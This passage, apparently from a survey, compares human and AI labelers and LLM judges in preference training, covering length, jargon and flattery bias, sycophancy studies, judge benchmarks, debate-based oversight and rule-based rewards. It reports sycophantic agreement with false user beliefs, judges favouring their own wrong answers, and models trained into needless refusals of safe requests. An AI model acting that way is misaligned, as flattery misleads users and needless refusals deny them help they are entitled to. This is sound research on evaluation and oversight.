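Bias toward length is easier to measure when the longer answer contains nothing new. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite responses to make them longer, more technical, vaguer, more flattering or more like a list, while changing as little else as possible. GPT-4o then rewrote each result in the opposite direction for comparison. Because both versions were GPT-4o rewrites, any traces of its style should appear in both.

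For each feature, three people judged 100 pairs. The researchers gave the same pairs to four reward models and three LLM judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). People preferred the longer version 33.7 percent of the time, while the reward models preferred it 60.1 percent of the time. People preferred the version with more jargon 20.9 percent of the time, compared with 47.5 percent for the reward models. The reward models chose the vaguer answer about 61 percent of the time and disagreed with the human majority on more than half of those pairs. The LLM judges differed from people most on length and vagueness.

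The result for length seems to conflict with the AlpacaEval data, in which people usually preferred the longer response. One explanation is that longer responses in ordinary data often contain more information, which gives people some reason to prefer them. When the extra words add little, most people choose the shorter version. The reward models seem to have learned to favor longer answers even when the added length contributes little information.

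Bharadwaj and colleagues found a similar pattern for jargon in a sample of 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one response used jargon, annotators chose it 54.4 percent of the time, but people mostly rejected jargon in the rewritten pairs. Technical terms may be more common in knowledgeable answers. A reward model that treats them as a sign of quality can therefore favor unnecessary jargon even if the annotators don't.

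These reward models learned from preference labels and may exaggerate patterns in them, so they are not AI labelers. The LLM judges are closer to what a developer would use for AI feedback. For both, however, the researchers measured error as disagreement with the human majority. For vagueness, that majority consisted of three of the authors, because the questions required knowledge of language research.

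Using people as the standard also affects what counts as an improvement. The researchers retrained the reward models on extra examples in which the padded, vague or otherwise altered response lost, and average disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent. Disagreement on flattery rose from 40.6 to 44.4 percent, although chance could explain the change. They called this overcorrection, since the reward models already chose flattering answers less often than people did. If people choose flattery too often, a reward model that chooses it less often might be an improvement.

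### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a tendency to tell users what they want to hear, even when it is wrong. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, collected 266 common misconceptions, such as the belief that carrots improve night vision. For each, they compared a persuasive response supporting the user's mistake with one that corrected it and explained why. They judged each pair with the preference model used to train Claude 2, a reward model trained on human labels for helpfulness and AI labels for harm. Five crowdworkers also judged each pair.

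Crowdworkers and the preference model both usually preferred the correct explanation to the sycophantic one, but both did worse as the misconceptions became harder. For the hardest group, the preference model chose the sycophantic response 45 percent of the time. Sharma and colleagues measured difficulty by how likely Claude 2 rated each claim to be true. A preference model related to Claude 2 may be especially likely to fail on claims that Claude 2 rated as plausible, so part of its decline may come from how difficulty was measured.

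The test was deliberately difficult. For each misconception, the researchers had a model generate 4,096 deceptive arguments and used another preference model to choose the best. The crowdworkers couldn't look anything up, but they had an advantage over many real users because they were judging someone else's mistaken belief and had no particular reason to defend it.

People and reward models can prefer flattery about equally often without making the same choices, so similar rates are weak evidence of a shared bias. On Bharadwaj and colleagues' rewritten pairs, people chose the more flattering response about half the time, and the reward models slightly less often. Yet the people and the reward models disagreed on 40.6 percent of the pairs, not far below the 50 percent expected if both had chosen at random. The LLM judges chose the more flattering response in roughly 75 to 85 percent of cases.

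An AI labeler's instructions can reduce or encourage sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers to the text their preference model judged, the model selected less sycophantic responses. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested whether instructions could encourage sycophancy. They chose 20 values, such as empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an LLM judge reward agreement, then trained a small model with grading rules that either emphasized or suppressed these values.

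After 1,000 training steps, the emphasized rules had produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement (failure to challenge a claim that needed correcting). The effect is small, and the researchers had chosen values likely to cause it. Randomly chosen values produced changes in both directions.

### Order and authorship

The order in which two responses appear can affect both human and AI judgements. In Wu and Aji's experiment, GPT-4 and Claude-1 leaned toward the first answer, while the experts leaned toward the second. The paper describes the crowdworkers inconsistently, as almost unbiased in one place and as preferring the first answer in another. Averaging over both orders, as Lee and colleagues did, largely cancels this bias in an AI labeler. Doing the same with people roughly doubles the cost, and an annotator may remember their first judgement.

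An LLM judge's preference for its own output is harder to correct. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) lists it among the biases of LLM judges. A judge that often chooses its own output isn't necessarily biased, because that output may be better, so researchers also need an independent judgement of which output is better.

Keough's *The Granularity Gap* (2026) did not find this preference. A Gemini judge rated responses from its own generation of Gemini models about 0.06 points more sycophantic than others on a five-point scale. The analysis can't show whether the judge was harsher on its own generation or those models really were more sycophantic. The human check was also weak, since the raters were the author and four others, three of them family members.

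People can be biased about authorship too. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) showed crowdworkers pairs of texts, one written by a person and the other by an AI model. For news summaries, the crowdworkers preferred the human-written text 45 percent of the time without authorship labels, 60.8 percent with correct labels, and 23.5 percent when the researchers secretly swapped the labels. The study didn't include AI judges, so it can't show whether they would react differently to the same labels.

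In preference training, both responses often come from the same model, so neither form of authorship bias directly favors either one. A labeler biased toward its own style could still favor the response closer to it. Authorship matters more when developers compare different models or include answers written by people.

### Shared biases and differences

Most of the results on AI labelers come from models released between 2023 and 2025, so a developer would need to repeat the tests on a current labeler.

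| Bias | People | AI models | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing long answers with minor errors over short correct ones | Crowdworkers did; experts were about even | GPT-4 and Claude-1 did | Shared |
| Favoring lists | Favored them | Reward models favored them about as much | Shared |
| Accepting persuasive support for a false belief | Sometimes, more often on hard topics | Sometimes, more often on hard topics | Shared |
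| Being influenced by order | Experts favored the second answer | GPT-4 and Claude-1 favored the first | Shared, in different directions |
| Overlooking major factual errors | Crowdworkers often did; experts did less | GPT-4 and Claude-1 did less than crowdworkers | Mainly human |
| Favoring padding, jargon or vagueness | Mostly rejected padding and jargon | Reward models often chose all three | Mainly AI |
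| Favoring a flattering tone | About half the time | LLM judges about 75 to 85 percent of the time | Mainly AI |
| Minding poor grammar more than major factual errors | Experts did not; crowdworkers were about even | GPT-4 and Claude-1 did | Mainly AI |
| Preferring one's own output | No matching test | Listed as a bias of LLM judges, but one Gemini judge did not show it | Unclear |
| Trusting a confident tone | Crowdworkers did | No matching test | Unclear |

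The AI models were better than crowdworkers at noticing factual errors, but several of their other biases were stronger, so these results don't support a general claim that AI labels are less biased than human ones. Whether AI labels are less biased also depends on which people the models replace, since the experts in Wu and Aji's study cared much more about accuracy than the crowdworkers did.

The table may overstate how many biases are found mainly in AI. Bharadwaj and colleagues chose features already known to be common in AI-written text and treated the human majority as correct. This design is well suited to finding faults in models, but it can't show when people's own preferences are mistaken. On lists, for example, the reward models chose the more structured answer 89.5 percent of the time but disagreed with people on only about 15 percent of pairs. They did well by this measure, although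 people and models might both choose lists too often.

### Reading the size of a bias

A preference for length, structure or agreement is a bias only when it goes beyond what the feature is worth. Comparing it with 50 percent can be misleading. Suppose the longer response is better in 550 of 1,000 pairs, and a labeler chooses as follows:

| | Chose the longer response | Chose the shorter response |
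|---|---|---|
| Longer response is better | 500 | 50 |
| Shorter response is better | 100 | 350 |

The labeler chose the longer response in 600 of 1,000 comparisons. That looks like a 10-point bias relative to an even split, but a 5-point bias relative to the 55 percent of comparisons in which the longer response was better. Neither figure shows that the labeler made 150 mistakes. The clearest sign of bias is that it chose the longer response in 22 percent of the cases where the shorter one was better, but chose the shorter response in only 9 percent of the cases where the longer one was better.

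Calculating these two error rates requires knowing which response is better. A controlled rewrite can help, but it rarely changes only one feature. In an example from Bharadwaj and colleagues, the short answer about exercise lists a few benefits, while the long version also recommends at least 30 minutes a day. Someone might prefer the long version for that detail. So the 33.7 percent of cases in which people chose the longer text can't all be counted as mistakes or all be excused.

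How often a preference model favors sycophantic responses also depends on the quality of the truthful alternative. Sharma and colleagues found that their model scored the sycophantic response higher 95 percent of the time when the alternative was a bare correction, such as "I don't think that's right." That figure reflects both a bias toward agreement and a reasonable preference for a full explanation. The comparison with detailed corrections, where the model usually scored the truthful response higher, is a better measure of sycophancy.

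Sorting examples by whether the feature is justified is another option. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did this for agreement in three datasets of human preferences. They used an LLM to grade how much each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The LLM's verdicts on inappropriate agreement matched those of three of the authors on 92 percent of a test set. For each dataset, they calculated how often the preferred response was more agreeable than the alternative, minus how often it was less so:

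| Type of claim | Anthropic's helpfulness and harm data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The last row would be negative if people rewarded agreement only when the user was right. It is slightly negative for Community Alignment, a study of diverse values with annotators from five countries. But Chatbot Arena's users favored agreement more on invalid claims than on valid ones. Part of that difference may come from the subject, since one row covers facts and the other covers moral or personal matters.

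The first row also shows how ties affect the apparent size of a bias. In Anthropic's data, the preferred response was more agreeable in 35.5 percent of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9 percent, a gap of 10.6 points. The rest were ties. Without the ties, the more agreeable response won 59 percent of the time. Only the 59 percent figure can be compared with a win rate from a study that didn't allow ties.

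A fair preference in the labels can still lead to a biased model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that if most users' claims in a dataset are valid, annotators may have good reason to favor agreeable responses. But a reward model trained on their choices might learn to reward agreement in general, even when the user is wrong.

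## Tests against answers known to be correct

One way to avoid biased reference labels is to use independent answers, which come from a proof, a test, a source text or the way researchers built the item. Agreement with these answers measures the accuracy of both people and AI labelers.

Researchers can use a problem whose solution a machine can check, such as a math question with a numerical answer or a program that must pass a set of tests. They can insert an error into a good response, as Wu and Aji did with false claims. Or they can ask a question about a document that makes the answer clear, and withhold the document from the judge.

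### Pairs built from checkable problems

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *JudgeBench*, wanted pairs in which the wrong response looks as good as the right one. They built 350 of them:

1. They took difficult questions with known answers from existing tests. The final set has 154 pairs on college-level knowledge, 98 on reasoning puzzles, 56 on math and 42 on programming.
2. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and each test's own checker marked the answers.
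3. They dropped the questions that GPT-4o always got right or always got wrong, and paired a correct response with an incorrect one for the rest.
4. They had a second model recheck the answers and dropped those on which it disagreed with the checker, because the checker had rejected some correct answers for their format.

Both responses in a pair come from the same model, so differences in style give a judge little help. But the method makes the pairs especially hard to judge for the model that wrote them. When Tan and colleagues built a second set from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, that model's accuracy as a judge fell to 44.8 percent, from 64.3 percent on the first set.

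Each judge saw every pair in both orders. It got credit if it chose the right response both times, or once with a tie the other time. These are the percentages correct with one standard prompt:

| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Math | Coding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.7 | 54.1 | 75.0 | 59.5 | 56.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.3 | 66.3 | 66.1 | 64.3 | 64.3 |
| o1-preview | 66.2 | 79.6 | 85.7 | 85.7 | 75.4 |
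| o3-mini (added after launch) | 67.5 | 89.8 | 87.5 | 100 | 80.9 |

With a simpler prompt, GPT-4o scored 50.9 percent, which is better than guessing, although Tan and colleagues describe it as no better. A judge that chose at random each time it saw a pair would pick the right response both times in only 25 percent of cases, and a judge that always chose the first response would score zero. A judge that always chose correctly on a third of the pairs and guessed on the others would score 50 percent.

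The same rule affects the comparison with reward models. Tan and colleagues found that a mid-sized reward model matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 64.3 percent. But a reward model scores each response separately, so order doesn't matter and random guessing would still get 50 percent. Some of the reward model's apparent strength may come from this easier scoring.

Scores have risen since then. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested newer judges on a quarter of their JudgeBench pairs, and seven of these judges were right 71 to 94 percent of the time.

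### The six subsets of RewardBench 2

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, covered more kinds of question. For most of their 1,865 prompts, a reward model or LLM judge has to pick the one good response out of four, so guessing earns 25 percent. About 70 percent of the prompts are unreleased questions from real chatbot users, which makes it less likely that models met them in training. The right answer has a different basis in each subset:

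| Subset | Prompts | What settles the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models agree on whether each response is accurate |
| Precise instructions | 160 | A program checks a rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" |
| Math | 183 | A majority vote, then a manual check of every item |
| Safety | 450 | Written rubrics, then a manual check of every item |
| Focus | 495 | The wrong responses answer a slightly altered prompt |
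| Ties | 102 | The question has several known right answers, such as the colors of the rainbow |

Ties uses a different score, which is high if a reward model rates every right answer above every wrong one and doesn't strongly prefer one right answer to another. Ties is a rare direct test for arbitrary preferences, because there is no good reason to prefer "red" to "green" as an answer when asked to name a color of the rainbow.

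Malik and colleagues write in their introduction that leading models score below 40 percent on precise instructions and below 70 percent on math. The results table in a revised version of the paper includes stronger models, the best of which, Skywork-Reward-V2, averages 84.1 percent. The top scores in that table are 66.3 percent on precise instructions and 89.8 percent on math. Cao and colleagues' seven newer judges were right on 89 to 94 percent of RewardBench 2 pairs, but those figures aren't comparable with the four-way scores because the judges chose between only two responses.

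The main results of both benchmarks compare models with each other. Without annotators' scores on the same items, they can't show whether an AI labeler makes fewer mistakes than the people it would replace.

### Grading questions the judge cannot answer

On JudgeBench, models were about as good at judging pairs of answers as at solving the same problems. GPT-4o solved 54.6 percent of the problems and judged 56.6 percent of the pairs correctly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.6 and 64.3 percent. The results differed by subject, however. All four models that Tan and colleagues tested on both tasks were better at solving programming problems than at judging answers to them, but better at judging answers to math problems than at solving them.

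Similar totals don't prove that a judge fails on the particular questions it can't solve. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) checked this question by question. Financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with full answers, spending about an hour on each, and the researchers added 40 math and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six language models answered all 200. Three annotators then marked each response correct or incorrect, and the researchers dropped the 14 percent of responses without a clear verdict.

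Five of the models then served as judges. In one task, they had to pick the correct response from a pair in which only one was correct. The table gives kappa between the judge and the annotators:

| Judge | Had it answered the question correctly? | No reference answer | Its own answer as reference | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
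| Phi 4 | Yes | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi 4 | No | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Yes | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | No | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

Without a correct reference answer, all three judges graded much worse on questions they had got wrong themselves, and Phi 4 did no better than chance. Giving them a reference answer closed most of the gap, and the small Qwen model could then grade more reliably than GPT-4o could without one.

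The reference has to be correct, but a model can write it. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the judges reached an average kappa of 0.69 with human-written references and 0.61 with GPT-4o answers that people had verified, compared with 0.46 with no reference. When the researchers edited a small mistake into the human-written references, kappa fell to 0.21, which is lower than with no reference.

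These figures probably slightly overstate how well the judges with references grade. The annotators saw the same human-written answers while grading, so some of the agreement comes from judges and annotators having read the same text.

An AI labeler often sees only the prompt and the responses. Krumdick and colleagues' evidence suggests that its labels will be least reliable on questions it can't answer itself, even if its average accuracy is high.

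### Planted bugs

Planted errors allow a direct comparison between people and AI models. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had contractors insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each bug as if they had caught it in a review. They asked the contractors to favor bugs that an AI critic missed in at least one of three attempts. Other contractors then reviewed the altered code, as did ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model that OpenAI had trained to write critiques.

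Raters saw the description of the planted bug, so they only had to decide whether a critique had caught it. This is much easier than deciding from scratch which of two critiques is better, a choice that style can influence.

Both AI critics caught substantially more planted bugs than the human reviewers did. The reviewers reported a median of five years' Python experience, spent about 50 minutes on each review and could run the code. McAleese and colleagues think the reviewers did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, but also because they didn't know some of the software libraries and some bugs were very hard to spot. The researchers add that other people could surely beat these models.

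The selection of bugs probably made the test harder for the AI critics than for people, which strengthens the result. But CriticGPT had trained mostly on planted bugs, so practice may explain some of its lead over ChatGPT. Raters preferred AI critiques to human ones more than 80 percent of the time on planted bugs, but only 63 percent of the time on bugs that ChatGPT had made.

A catch rate also ignores false alarms, since a critic that flagged every line would catch every bug. The AI critics sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as the AI critics did alone, and reported fewer that didn't exist.

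### Judges without the source text

Some errors can't be detected without seeing the relevant document. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes an assistant that retrieved three passages about adding a second floor to a house, then told the user that the passages didn't give the cost. The answer sounds careful, and an LLM judge that saw only the answer found nothing wrong in three attempts. When the judge was also shown the passages, it found that one of them gave a price of $100 to $300 per square foot.

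Kumar and colleagues tested three judges on LLM-AggreFact, a dataset of claims labeled by whether a source supports them. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of unsupported claims that a judge flags and the share of supported claims that it accepts, so guessing earns 50 percent. The judges scored between 56.5 and 58.7 percent without the source and between 77.5 and 79.5 percent with it. The judges' prices differed at least tenfold, but paying more didn't make up for the missing source.

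When a judge of news summaries could not see the article, giving it a good reference summary did not help. It scored 55.2 percent with the reference, slightly below the 56.5 percent it scored without it. An article has many acceptable summaries, so a response can differ from the reference without being wrong. A reference did help on questions with a single right answer, as Krumdick and colleagues also found.

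A debate between models that have read a source may help a judge who can't read it. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about science-fiction stories, each with a right answer and a tempting wrong one. The researchers kept only questions that every reader had answered correctly when given unlimited time. Two models argued for opposite answers over three rounds and could quote the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine. For comparison, in a condition called consultancy, the judge questioned a single model that had to defend one answer, which was wrong half the time.

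| What the judge saw | LLM judge correct | Human judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| The full story | 92.5% | 89% (from an earlier study) |

Judges reached more correct verdicts when the debating models were more persuasive, because the extra skill helped the side with the right answer more. They reached fewer when consultants were more persuasive, which fits Wen and colleagues' finding that hurried evaluators approve wrong answers when the arguments are convincing. Having an opponent seems to help judges, although the genuine quotations also gave them some direct evidence from the story.

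*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to math, coding, logic and questions about images, with weaker language models as the judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant was randomly assigned a side, but stronger debaters improved the judges' accuracy less than in earlier studies. Beating consultancy doesn't show that debate is better than letting the judge answer alone, because a consultant assigned the wrong side is trying to mislead the judge.

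### The same decisions under two sets of labels

*Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, November 2026) shows how much a judgment of AI can depend on the reference answers. In the study, 51 Hungarian high-school students looked for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays, once alone and once with suggestions from an AI classifier, in sessions 28 days apart. The X-rays came from a public repository, and the classifier had learned from that repository's labels. The study tested people with AI help, not an AI labeler, but the same problem arises when an AI labeler is scored against the kind of labels it learned from.

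AI help raised the students' accuracy from 60.4 to 65.3 percent, measured against the repository's labels (p = 0.002). A radiologist and two radiology residents then graded the 50 images without seeing those labels, and together they placed 23 in a doubtful category between healthy and arthritic. On the other 27, accuracy measured against the panel's grades rose from 78.4 to 80.8 percent, which was not a significant gain (p = 0.178).

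The selection of images explains much of this change. The table gives odds ratios, which compare the odds of a correct answer with and without AI help, so a value of 1 means no effect:

| Reference | Images | Odds ratio | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository | All 50 | 1.23 | 0.002 |
| Panel | 27 clear | 1.16 | 0.178 |
| Repository | Same 27 | 1.14 | 0.087 |
| Repository | 23 doubtful | 1.37 | below 0.001 |
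| Panel, doubtful counted as healthy | All 50 | 1.02 | 0.841 |
| Panel, doubtful counted as arthritic | All 50 | 1.11 | 0.271 |

On the 27 clear images, the repository's labels and the panel's labels gave almost the same estimate, so the new labels didn't cause the drop there. Most of the original benefit came from the 23 images that the panel couldn't classify, where the classifier had steered students toward the repository's labels. The last two rows are the fairest test of the labels because they keep all 50 images. Neither row shows a significant benefit.

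These results don't prove that AI help was useless. The uncertainty range for the panel's estimate on the 27 clear images runs from 0.93 to 1.45, which includes the original 1.23. Baltay and colleagues also found a small gain on the clear images (1.5 points, p = 0.046) when they compared each student's answers before and after seeing the AI suggestion.

The panel is not clearly closer to the truth than the repository either. Its members' first grades had a kappa of only 0.18 on the full five-point scale and 0.38 on the choice between healthy and arthritic. The panel is a second expert opinion, not a strictly independent answer. Baltay and colleagues therefore claim only that their conclusions were unstable across two expert references.

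### Wrong and missing answer keys

Reference answers can be flawed even when a question has a definite answer. Krumdick and colleagues checked the reference answers that GPT-4 had written for 40 math and reasoning questions in MT-Bench and found that 15 were wrong or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning.

Errors in the key matter more as judges improve. If a key is wrong on 5 percent of pairs, then by the limits worked out earlier, a judge that scores 94 percent against it could have a true error rate anywhere from 1 to 11 percent.

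Malik and colleagues had two language models agree on the answer key for factuality, which works well only if the models tend to make different mistakes. If two models are each wrong on 10 percent of responses and their mistakes are independent, about 1 percent of the labels they agree on will be wrong. If half of each model's mistakes coincide with the other's, nearly 6 percent will be. Malik and colleagues spot-checked the results, which reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it.

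AI judges share many mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 errors that one grading model made on HealthBench, a test of health advice. Three LLM judges repeated the error in 55.8 percent of their verdicts, about twice the 27.5 percent expected if their mistakes were independent.

Researchers may not need an answer key if they only want to rank models. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, prove that an imperfect judge can rank models correctly when it marks each answer right or wrong. The judge must accept right answers more often than wrong ones, and its error rates must be the same for every model. For example, suppose a judge accepts 80 percent of right answers and 30 percent of wrong ones. A model that is right 60 percent of the time will score 60 percent, and a model that is right 50 percent of the time will score 55 percent.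 The gap shrinks from 10 points to 5, but the order is correct. With three or more grades, such as poor, fair and good, researchers generally cannot recover the true order, even with unlimited data.

Equal error rates are a hard condition to meet. If the judge accepts half of the weaker model's wrong answers, perhaps because they are well written, that model scores 65 percent and takes the lead. On math problems with checkable solutions, *From Calculation to Adjudication* found that LLM judges tend to favor stronger models even when their answers are wrong. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges accepted their own wrong answers more often than those of other models. Checking whether a judge treats models alike therefore still requires known answers.

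### From checkable questions to tone and harm

Annotators often judge things that have no provably correct answer, such as whether a reply to a grieving user is too cold or how much detail a worried patient needs. An AI labeler's accuracy on checkable questions is useful evidence of how well it makes these judgments only if skill at answering checkable questions carries over to them.

A model's skill at judging doesn't always carry over from one subject to another, even when both have checkable answers. On JudgeBench, GPT-4o was right on 75 percent of math pairs but only 51 percent of knowledge pairs. On RewardBench 2, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest math score (89.8 percent) and the lowest safety score (88.1 percent) of the 21 leading models in Malik and colleagues' table. The RewardBench 2 result is only weak evidence that judging math and judging safety are separate skills, because the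 safety scores were all fairly close and a table of only high-average models tends to exclude those that are weak at both.

Cao and colleagues provide the best recent evidence because they tested the same judges on both checkable questions and preferences. Seven judges were right on 71 to 94 percent of pairs in JudgeBench, which has checkable answers. They matched the labels on 59 to 66 percent of pairs in the preference dataset Arena-Expert and 77 to 80 percent in another, UltraFeedback. The judges therefore differed much more in accuracy on checkable questions than in agreement with preference labels.

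One explanation is that the preference labels are noisy, which would lower even an excellent judge's scores. Another is that being good at finding correct answers doesn't help a judge weigh the qualities that the preferences depend on. The preference datasets have no independent answers to check the labels against, so we can't tell from the scores which explanation is right.

The second explanation has some support. Cao and colleagues found that the qualities that predict the winning response differ between datasets. Longer responses tended to win in Nectar, a preference dataset, and to lose in PPE Best-of-K, a benchmark of correctness. A labeler that learned from one of these how to treat length would often be wrong on the other.

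Judges also seem to agree more about harm than about correctness. When two of Cao and colleagues' judges chose different winners, they still agreed 91.5 percent of the time on which response was more harmful, but only 66 percent of the time on which had the correct final answer. The frequent disagreement about correctness means that at least one judge is often wrong, while the agreement about harm could reflect either accuracy or a shared bias.

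## Written rules as the standard

No test can prove that a refusal is too preachy or that a novelist's question about poisons deserves an answer. A developer can still write down how the model should behave in such cases and count a label as correct if it follows that policy, even if a typical annotator would have chosen differently. Under a rule that padding counts against a response, annotators who reward padding are making a mistake, and researchers can show, without asking anyone which response they prefer, that an AI labeler does better. But someone still has to write the rules and decide what they mean in each case.

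### From a written policy to a reward

Mu and colleagues at OpenAI developed a detailed example of this approach, called rule-based rewards. They began with an example policy on erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm, which assigns each request one of three kinds of response. A hard refusal is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. A soft refusal, for users who talk about harming themselves, also acknowledges how the user feels. All other requests should get a full answer, including safe requests on sensitive subjects, such as classifying a hateful message.

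Mu and colleagues found that language models were less accurate when they rated a response against a whole policy than when they answered one narrow question about it. They therefore broke the policy into 21 yes-or-no propositions, such as "the response contains judgmental language". The reward is built up as follows:

1. A grader model reads a response, one proposition and a prompt that explains the relevant rules with a few examples. Its probability of answering "yes" becomes a number, φ.
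2. The researchers multiply the relevant probabilities to estimate how likely the response is to fall into each of five classes, from ideal to disallowed. These estimates serve as further values of φ.
3. For each of about 6,700 prompts, a model writes four responses with chosen traits, such as one perfect refusal, two flawed refusals and one response with the forbidden content. The written policy determines how the four should rank.
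4. A fitting procedure finds weights, w, that make the total reward rank the responses in that order.

The total reward is:

total reward = R + Σᵢ wᵢφᵢ

Here R is the score from an ordinary reward model trained on human judgements of helpfulness. Suppose a refusal that lectures the user has an R of 2.0 and a 95 percent probability of judgmental language, according to the grader, while a plain refusal has an R of 1.5 and a 5 percent probability. With a weight of −1 on that proposition, the totals are 1.05 and 1.45, so the plain refusal scores higher. The fitting procedure is designed to produce a lead of at least one point, so for this pair alone it would move the weight to about −1.7.

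People judged individual responses for safety at only one stage, when the researchers labeled 518 synthetic completions by hand to tune the grader's prompts. They marked whether each proposition was true. They tested graders of four sizes against these labels, and average accuracy rose from 43.8 percent for the smallest to 93.6 percent for the largest.

The 93.6 percent figure probably overstates the grader's accuracy on new responses, because Mu and colleagues revised the prompts by studying its mistakes on these completions. Some propositions are also easy to get right by always giving the same answer. On threatening language, the largest grader was right 99.6 percent of the time and the smallest only 2.9 percent. This suggests that the smallest grader nearly always answered "yes" and that few completions contained threats. If so, a grader that always answered "no" would have scored about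 97 percent. The largest grader did worst on whether a response fully complied with the request (82.9 percent), which is harder to judge and matters more.

### Rule-based rewards against human labels

For comparison, Mu and colleagues trained another model on safety ratings from annotators who knew the written policy well. A third model had only the helpfulness data. Human evaluators then judged the responses of all three:

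| Training | Responses without unsafe content | Safe requests answered | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the first two columns, so it is low if either is low. The model with rule-based rewards did best because it refused only 3 percent of safe requests, compared with about 15 percent for the model trained on human ratings.

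However, the model with no safety data also beat the one trained on human ratings. This is a strange result for a safety test, and it arises partly because F1 gives safety and willingness to answer equal weight, while the safety score covers all the prompts, about 80 percent of which were safe. On 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, a separate classifier, Llama Guard 2, flagged 14 percent of responses from the model with no safety data, 5 percent from the rule-based one and 1 percent from the one trained on human ratings. A developer who worried mainly about unsafe answers might prefer the human ratings.

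The human evaluators were researchers on the team who knew the written policy extremely well and didn't know which model had written each response. This made them well placed to judge whether a response followed the policy, but their verdicts are weaker evidence that anyone outside the team would prefer the result.

The automatic tests have a different weakness. Most of them reused the graders from training, so if a grader mistakes some phrase for a proper apology, training rewards the phrase and the test then counts it as a success. Mu and colleagues warn about such correlated errors and included other graders for this reason. On XSTest, a public set of safe prompts that sound dangerous, GPT-4 judged that the rule-based model answered 99.5 percent and the model trained on human ratings answered 95.5 percent. This difference is in the same direction as in the human evaluation, but it is 4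 points instead of 12.

It is also unclear how much of the difference comes from the annotators' judgement. The first model trained on their ratings refused every safe request in the test. The researchers traced this to the selection of examples, because they had asked annotators to collect varied responses without saying how often a safe prompt should come with a bad refusal. Only a third of the safe prompts had one. As a result, the data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones, and the reward model scored needless refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. The 84.7 percent in the table comes from a model trained after the researchers added refusals to the data by hand.

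This is more a fault in the data's design than a bias in the annotators, who may have correctly rated every response they saw. Rule-based rewards avoid it because the grader penalizes a needless refusal whenever the model produces one during training. When Mu and colleagues added the rule-based reward to the reward model trained on human ratings, needless refusals fell by 16 percentage points in a medium-sized model.

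The experiment is good evidence that rule-based rewards are an efficient way to enforce a written policy, but it doesn't isolate the effect of replacing people with a model. A more direct test would have annotators answer the same 21 yes-or-no questions and would put their answers into the same formula, so that only the labeler differed.

### Earlier uses of researchers' rules and rankings

Bai and colleagues had already used researchers' judgements as the reference in a simpler way. Before training with AI labels for harm, they tested whether language models could pick the better response in 438 pairs. Anthropic researchers had written the conversations and ranked the responses for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. On the first 221 pairs, from an earlier project, models were right well over 90 percent of the time, so the team wrote 217 harder ones. These mostly concerned subtle harms,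 and in some the researchers ranked a harmless and helpful response above an evasive one. Large language models that wrote out their reasoning were nearly as accurate as preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

This test doesn't reward an AI labeler for copying crowdworkers, but its answer key reflects the researchers' own objection to evasive answers, as did their later instructions to raters. A preference model that had learned from crowdworkers to reward evasion would lose points on pairs where the key ranks the evasive answer lower, which is fair only if the researchers were right about evasion. The key also consists of rankings instead of rules, so someone who disagrees with a ranking has no stated reason to dispute.

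In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) wrote 23 rules for Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that could search the web. The rules were specific, such as "Do not offer financial advice", and human raters were asked about one at a time. To test whether specific rules made raters more consistent, the researchers had two raters judge each conversation against the specific harm rules and against a general rule not to say anything harmful. Agreement between raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.53 for whether the chatbot had broken any specific rule and 0.37 for whether it had broken the general one.

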